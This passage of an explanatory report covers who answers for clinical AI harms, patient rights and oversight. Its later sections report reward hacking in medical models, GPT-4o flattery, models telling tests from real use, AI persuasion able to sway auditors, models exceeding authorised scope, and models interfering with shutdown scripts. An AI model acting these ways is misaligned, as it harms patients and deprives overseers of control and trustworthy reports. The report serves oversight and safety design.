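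The Medical Protection Society warns that this could happen in Britain. Arab48's *بريطانيا* (2026) reports the society's example, in which a system wrongly recommends a higher dose of the blood thinner warfarin and the patient bleeds severely. The society says current law could make the doctor fully liable. It wants the government to treat AI systems as products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, so that developers would share the liability. The society defends doctors accused of malpractice, so its members would benefit from this change, but its example shows a real weakness in relying on a doctor's signature.

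Radiologists disagree about who should answer for an AI system's mistakes. According to *Radiologist burnout*, 41 percent of those in a European survey expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility, and another 41 percent favored sharing it with the manufacturer.

The case for keeping a named person responsible is that someone who could be sued or lose a licence has a strong reason to refuse to work with an unsafe system. Without such a person, the developer can blame the hospital's records and the hospital can blame the model, and the patient may find nobody willing to explain what happened.

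A threat of punishment makes an institution more careful only if it falls on someone who can change what the institution does. The physician with one minute per prescription can't hire more reviewers or withdraw the product. A chief medical officer who can do both would be a better person to hold accountable. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* explains that the AMA supports a similar principle in its October guidance on AI agents, which would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The reviewing physician would still answer for approving a tenfold overdose, because he could have caught it.

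### Europe's new product law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect even if the manufacturer was not careless. A foundation model inside a medical product may count as a component, in which case the patient could also sue the model's developer. The directive covers medically recognized psychological harm as well as physical injury.

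The patient must still prove that she suffered damage, that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Madeira and colleagues describe several rules that make this easier:

- If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence.
- If the company doesn't disclose it, the court may presume that the product was defective.
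- The court may also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.
- If she establishes a defect of a kind likely to cause her injury, the court may presume that it did.

In the blood thinner case, disclosed logs might show that the system missed the ulcer because it never read discharge letters. If the court considered that a defect, it could presume that the defect caused the bleed, and the company would have to present evidence to rebut the presumption. The claimant might therefore win in Europe even if her evidence showed that the mistake caused only a third of such bleeds, which would not be enough in America. But if the system had all the facts and weighed them badly, she would still have to persuade the court that a wrong answer amounted to a defect.

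The directive also doesn't cover a hospital that trained its staff badly or a physician who overrode good advice. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence and, in some cases, presume that a breach of duty led to the AI output that caused the harm. The Commission's 2025 work program listed the proposal for withdrawal because no agreement was in sight. Patients who sue a hospital or doctor therefore still depend on national law, which varies. Italy, for example, passed a law in 2025 that keeps clinical decisions with humans. Madeira and colleagues warn that this may leave clinicians with extensive responsibility unless they can recover money from whoever supplied or deployed a faulty system.

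### The American proposals

In the United States, doctors are asking lawmakers to move liability away from them. The American Medical Association (AMA) published a brief on clinical AI liability on 29 October 2026, and its House of Delegates adopted a policy on 9 November. According to Bettelheim, the AMA wants laws that protect physicians when an AI product used as intended injures a patient. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals, insurers and others that require doctors to use a product would be responsible for any harmful errors that result.

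Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA also objects to indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. Such a clause can make a hospital or medical practice pay the vendor's legal costs even if the vendor's product was at fault.

The AMA's August framework describes physicians as ultimately responsible for decisions about patients, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. That is compatible with the November policy if physicians answer for their own judgment and companies pay for defective products. But NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the policy would also protect physicians from liability when they decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation.

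That protection could leave some patients with nobody to sue. If the physician overrides correct advice and the woman has a stroke, she cannot blame a defective product, because the system's advice was right. If the law provided only that rejecting AI advice is not negligent in itself, she could still argue that he was careless to wait. If it barred her claim altogether, she would get no compensation, and doctors would lose one reason to take good advice seriously.

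Congress is further from a decision. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) describes a draft bill, the PATIENT AI Act, that Senator Bill Cassidy released on 29 October. The bill would convene a public meeting to recommend how to divide liability among providers, facilities, insurers, developers and others, but would not divide it itself. Cassidy leaves the Senate at the end of the year, so someone else would have to carry the bill forward.

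### Who should pay

Strict liability would make developers pay for harm from their systems without proof of carelessness. Developers control the design and can spread the cost across all their customers. But strict liability could make a safer system cost more than a doctor. Suppose an AI system seriously harms 100 patients in a million and doctors harm 200, and each injury costs $500,000. If the developer pays for every injury, liability costs $50 per patient. If only one in ten patients harmed by doctors can prove negligence, doctors' liability costs $10 per patient. A clinic choosing on price would then prefer doctors, who harm twice as many patients. Limiting strict liability to defects, as Europe does, reduces this problem but leaves patients to prove the defect.

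Compulsory insurance ensures that a small company can pay when it loses a case. An insurer might also demand tests before offering cover, or charge more for a system with a poor record. But insurance doesn't settle who is liable, and insurers have little experience to base prices on. They also normally rely on accidents being mostly independent, whereas one bad update could injure patients at 400 clinics in the same month and exhaust the company's cover.

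No-fault schemes pay injured patients from a common fund without having to establish who was at fault. New Zealand has long compensated treatment injuries this way and largely bars patients from suing over them. Such a scheme would help the 20 patients who bled because of wrong advice but couldn't prove it, as long as it didn't require the same proof of causation. A scheme must also distinguish avoidable harm from the ordinary risks of treatment. One of Denmark's tests is whether an experienced specialist would have avoided the injury. That test would miss errors that only a stronger system could have avoided. Madeira and colleagues add that no-fault compensation can weaken the incentive to prevent harm unless regulators enforce safety rules and the fund can recover money from those responsible.

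A safe harbour protects clinicians from liability if they meet certain conditions. If it protected them only when they followed a certified system, it would encourage them to approve everything the system recommended. A better version would protect physicians who did their assigned checks, such as the narrow duties Price proposes, and recorded their reasons, whatever they decided. Physicians would still be liable for skipping those steps, developers for defects in the system, and hospitals for how it was used.

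### What patients should know and be able to challenge

Madeira and colleagues propose that clinicians disclose AI involvement when it matters to a patient's consent, trust or understanding of their care. Clinicians would disclose the use of a system that chooses between two dangerous treatments, but not software that corrects spelling in a note. American disclosure rules vary by state, and the AMA lists disclosure among its priorities for state policy. California requires health providers to label messages about a patient's health written by generative AI and to explain how to reach a person. But the rule doesn't apply if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message, so the patient may never learn that AI wrote it, even if the review was hurried.

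A useful explanation for the woman would include what the system recommended, whether her physician agreed, which facts mattered most and what the alternative was. She doesn't need an account of the model's calculations. If she is harmed, she also needs the hospital to keep the inputs, the output and the model version, because without them neither she nor her lawyer can find out what went wrong.

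European data protection law gives people some right to contest significant decisions that a machine makes alone, and to have a person reconsider them. A hospital could try to avoid these obligations by adding a human reviewer, but under official guidance, token human involvement is not enough. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions, but this right generally doesn't cover AI regulated as a medical device.

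An appeal must also be fast enough to affect treatment. If the woman objects to restarting her blood thinner and a committee takes three weeks to answer, she will have gone without it for most of the month her physician wanted to wait. A hospital could instead offer a same-day second opinion from a specialist who can question her and has the authority to change the order. The specialist, like her physician, may be less accurate than the system, but the woman can refuse the drug whatever either of them recommends.

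## What if the system can mislead its overseers or cannot be switched off?

The checks described so far assume that a system's mistakes don't depend on who is checking. A pharmacist who checks 100 of a system's 1,000 prescriptions learns about the other 900 only if the system wrote them all the same way. Training could make this assumption false. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that graders approve, so a model may learn to win approval in ways that don't help patients. Researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers intended.

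Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to phone patients after they go home, and the supplier has trained it to reduce readmissions within 30 days. Of 1,000 patients, 150 normally return. The system could prevent 30 of these readmissions either by noticing early that some patients have stopped taking their medicine, or by telling worried patients that their symptoms are normal and that they should wait. Either way, the readmission rate falls from 15 to 12 percent. If discouraging patients happened to earn a reward during training, the system would learn to do it more often, even without any intent to harm them.

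Hospitals run by people face the same temptation. Medicare began penalizing American hospitals for high readmission rates in 2012. Wadhera and colleagues reported in JAMA in 2018 that deaths among heart failure patients in the month after discharge had risen under the program, though other researchers dispute that the penalties caused the increase. A hospital could catch a system that discourages patients by counting deaths at home and visits to other hospitals, using records the system doesn't write.

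### Learning to please the grader

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers produced it in a small language model trained to answer health questions. Another model scored each answer against a checklist, and training made high-scoring kinds of answer more common. The checklist score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on separate criteria, written by physicians and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

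Part of the problem was that the points were added up, so a model could make up for missing the most important advice by including several trivial items. The researchers edited some answers to see how the reward changed. Naming a specific medical item without analyzing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters. The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer should not bury its advice to seek care.

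The researchers then gave credit for a group of related criteria only if the answer met all of them. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still far below the model's starting score. These models were much smaller than those a hospital would probably use, and an AI judge rather than clinicians applied the physicians' criteria.

A stronger AI grader can reduce the number of undeserved points a model learns to earn, but it doesn't guarantee better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical questions, using either a weak or a strong AI grader to score answers against a checklist. Among the points a model had newly learned to earn, the share that three leading models would all have refused rose from 39 to 65 percent during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent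 with the strong one. Even with the strong grader, judges who saw no checklist preferred the answers the model gave before training, because the checklist had left out things that mattered. If a medical system were better than every available grader, its developer would have no stronger grader to use.

Other medical projects have run into cruder tricks. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that added rare diseases to every case to score points. According to *Doctor-R1* (2025), a model in early training repeated empathetic statements to raise its empathy score while giving patients little information. The developers were reading about 50 high-scoring conversations a day, and repeated sympathy is easy for a person to notice. The same reader would find it much harder to notice a trick that looked like good medicine.

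### Flattery, test recognition and persuasion

Most of the other evidence concerns general models, and none of it comes from clinical use. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update had done well in its standard tests before release.

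Models also defer to clinicians in experiments. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomized trial. When the model answered after the clinician, its answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent when it answered first. Some of that agreement may have been justified, since *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that a clinician's input can make a model's recommendations better or worse. But a physician who tells the system her diagnosis and then asks for a second opinion may get her own opinion back. If she reaches her own conclusion first, as suggested earlier, she should withhold it until the model has answered.

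There is also evidence that models can often distinguish tests from real use. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and conversations, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Given a random example of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. This does not show that models behave worse when nobody is testing them. But if a medical system did, 3,000 safe test cases would reveal nothing about its behavior in ordinary care.

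A system that can persuade people could talk an overseer out of a justified objection. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it. AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. Of the participants who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with people. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

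Much of this advantage came from the amount of information the AI could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) likewise reports that, in large experiments, including many facts in a message mattered more than tailoring it to the listener.

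Hackenburg and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could sway the people who audit them, but they did not test this. Their participants were members of the public discussing politics, and a physician might be harder to persuade about a patient. But explanations can raise trust in wrong answers, and *AI Consilium* (2026) cites another example, a study by Umerenkov and others in which a language model's error-prone explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis. A hospital could limit the system to a few sentences, with links to the patient's record, so that it can't persuade a physician through the sheer number of arguments. But the physician might then miss a detail that should have changed her mind.

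Developers have also reported models exceeding what their operators had authorized. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. A hospital that lets an agent renew prescriptions but not change doses should therefore have the pharmacy's software block the agent's dose changes, rather than rely on telling the agent not to make them.

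### Setting one system to criticize another

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help weaker judges supervise stronger AI systems, often by using other AI systems. In the blood thinner case, a second model could criticize the plan to restart the drug today, perhaps by pointing out that the woman mentioned taking ibuprofen in a message to the clinic last week. Her physician can read the message himself, so he doesn't need to be as good as either model to use the criticism. In a debate, one model would argue for restarting today and another for waiting, and the physician would decide between them. The hope is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it when the two models are equally capable.

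The test closest to medicine used claims about COVID-19. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of whom were skeptical of mainstream views on the disease. Participants judged whether a claim was true, questioned either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer about half the time, and then judged the claim again. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with questions about little-known scientific and technological developments.

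| Share of human judgments that were right | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments and a single adviser did not. But the judges in the second experiment were choosing between two answers, so guessing would have been right half the time. Their accuracy started below 50% because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a mistaken belief about the topic, and even after the debate they were wrong more than 40% of the time.

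The single adviser's failures resemble the danger in a hospital more closely. In 140 of Rahman's sessions, a person began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, and the person kept the right answer in only 49 percent of those sessions. Physicians with one persuasive system and no critic are in a similar position, though they know more about medicine than these participants knew about virology.

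Replacing the human judge with a cheaper, weaker model gave mixed results. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent in one of Carro's comparisons, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, a drop that was not statistically significant. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. On programming and logic problems, debate helped in three of their five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. A single criticism gave most of the benefit, so a hospital might not need a full debate.

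Debate may also reduce reward hacking if developers use it during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 percent, compared with 77.3 percent when the model was trained on the correct answers. But in early runs the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to 150 words or fewer. The researchers could tell when the judge was being fooled because mathematics has answers they can check, but nobody could tell for most treatment decisions.

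*BLUEmed* (2026) uses a limited form of debate to check clinical notes for errors. Two AI experts, each using a different medical reference, examine a note and argue for up to two rounds if they disagree. A third model decides after seeing their arguments and the evidence from the references, but not the note, so it may be unable to notice a detail that both experts overlooked.

None of these experiments asked physicians to judge treatment decisions. In the blood thinner case, a critic could point out the ibuprofen or a missing test. But if both sides agreed on the facts and disagreed only about how to weigh the risk of a stroke against the risk of a bleed, the physician would hear two good arguments and couldn't settle the disagreement by checking facts.

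### When the checker makes the same mistake

The main objection to using AI as a checker is that models with similar training make similar errors. Suppose a system is wrong for 10 patients in 1,000. A checker whose errors are independent of the system's, and which catches 90% of mistakes, would miss an average of one. If the checker has the same blind spot in six of those cases and catches 90% of the rest, it would miss an average of 6.4. The hospital couldn't see the difference in the checker's reports, because neither system flags a mistake they share.

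This problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same for more accurate models, and for models that share a developer or architecture. Buying the checker from another company therefore helps, but perhaps not much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The figure for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Medical errors may be less correlated than forecasting errors, but a hospital shouldn't assume they are.

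*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, gives the same warning about AI judges. The earlier study of AI Consult in Kenya, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), shows why shared weaknesses are hard to rule out. Physicians' ratings showed a 13 percent reduction in treatment errors. Two OpenAI models also rated the records, and their ratings showed reductions of 21.5 and 19.1 percent. The models may have detected improvements that the physicians missed, or, because the tool also uses an OpenAI model, they may have scored its advice higher because it resembled their own. They agreed with the physicians more often than the physicians agreed with one another, but that doesn't show which explanation is right.

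Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure shared errors before adopting a system. Clinicians and the model would work through the same cases separately, and evaluators would count how often both were wrong. In their hypothetical example of 1,000 cases, clinicians are wrong in 9.5 percent and the model in 7.5 percent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7 percent of cases. In the example, both are wrong in 1.5 percent, about twice as many, so each is a weaker check on the other than it would be if their errors were independent.

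The measurement takes a lot of work. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a pair if it might share more than 1.2 times as many errors as chance predicts. At the error rates in their example, an independent pair would pass only 3 percent of audits with 1,000 cases and 60 percent of audits with 20,000. Auditors must also know the right answer in every case, and should repeat the audit whenever the supplier changes the model. The same method could compare a second AI system with a physician as checkers. In the Max Planck research on mixed groups of people and AI, models' errors were more like one another's than like people's, so even a less accurate physician could be a useful check.

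### Hospitals that can't work without the system

Detecting a fault protects patients only if the hospital can then stop using the system. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* holds that oversight is meaningful only if clinicians can proceed safely when the system is unavailable.

Suppose a group of clinics treats 1,000 patients a day. Without AI it needs 50 physicians, who see 20 patients each. With AI it needs only 10, and over several years the other 40 leave. The clinics then discover that an update is seriously harming 5 patients in 1,000 who would have been safe with a physician. If they switch the system off, the 10 physicians can see 200 patients and the other 800 must wait. If waiting seriously harms 2 percent of them, that is 16 patients a day, compared with 5 if the faulty system stays on. The managers have full authority to switch it off, but doing so would harm more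 patients.

In this example, a shutdown would be the safer choice only if it left no more than about 240 patients waiting, so the clinics would need at least 38 physicians. Paying them would use up most of the savings that the clinics bought the system to achieve. Hiring staff after a fault appears would take months, and the available doctors might have little recent practice.

When hospitals depend on a supplier, its failure can disrupt care even if its product makes no medical decisions. In February 2024, a cyberattack disabled Change Healthcare, an American company that processes insurance claims and prescriptions. In an American Hospital Association survey, 74 percent of hospitals reported direct effects on patient care. A foundation model that diagnosed patients at hundreds of hospitals could cause far more disruption if it failed.

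A supplier can also change or withdraw a model deliberately. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days after many complained. Companies that had built products on GPT-4o kept their access, and a hospital's contract would normally require notice. But the supplier still decides when to retire a model, and *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that clinicians who rely on a system can't modify its updates.

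With only a few suppliers on the market, a hospital that can't leave its current one has little power to demand audit rights, a fixed version or a lower price. Similarly, the FDA could order an unsafe product off the market, but officials might hesitate if a third of the country's clinics had no other way to see patients.

### What a usable off switch requires

The off switch has to be outside the system. In laboratory tests that Palisade Research published in 2025, some models interfered with a script for shutting them down. A hospital shouldn't depend on a system's cooperation to stop it when the hospital can revoke the system's access to the health record and tell the pharmacy to reject its prescriptions.

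Amoei and colleagues would give named people the power to pause the tool. Those people should also agree in advance on when to use it, because a persuasive system, or a supplier with money at stake, could talk them into waiting. Suppose a hospital normally sees one severe bleed a week among patients on blood thinners and decides to pause the system after any week with four or more. If bleeds occur independently, chance alone would trigger a pause about once a year. If a fault tripled the rate to three a week, the rule would take about three weeks on average to trigger a pause. That is slow, but staff can apply the rule without understanding the system's reasoning or refuting its arguments.

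Shutting down one function is much easier than shutting down everything. If the fault affects only the 20 patients a day who need a decision about restarting a blood thinner, the clinics need one spare physician instead of 28. Suppliers should build products so that a hospital can turn off one kind of decision and keep the rest. The hospital also needs a list of the system's unfinished tasks, such as an insulin dose that it was due to raise the next day.

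Hospitals already practise working without their electronic records, and they could rehearse an AI shutdown in the same way. One clinic might turn off one function for a day every three months, with extra staff ready. The hospital would learn how long the last automated order takes to stop, how many patients have to wait and whether the doctors can still do the work. The doctors would also get some practice.

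A second supplier can keep patients from waiting if the hospital has already connected its product to the records and tested it on local patients. The product should run on a different foundation model, since two products built on the same model could become unavailable on the same day. But even different models tend to share errors, so a second supplier protects a hospital better against an outage than against bad advice.

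The remaining safeguard is to set limits on the system before anyone suspects a fault. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research more*, compare human-on-the-loop oversight to a school principal who doesn't know about a problem until a student arrives at the office. This works only if the AI recognizes its own limits and calls a doctor, which they say it does badly. A system rewarded for finishing cases without a doctor might call even less often. Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026), in *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, would instead require a person to step in whenever a decision crosses a preset threshold, for example because it is high-risk or irreversible. They also propose a separate module to review the ethics of an agent's decisions, but would let developers build it into the agent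 itself, where it would probably share the agent's faults.

A hospital could enforce such a threshold in its ordering software, sending every patient who has bled in the past 90 days to a physician regardless of what the system recommends. The decision about the woman's blood thinner would then return to a physician, who is right for 80 percent of such patients, compared with 90 percent for the system. The hospital would accept about 10 more wrong decisions per 100 patients to ensure that it still has someone able to make these decisions.
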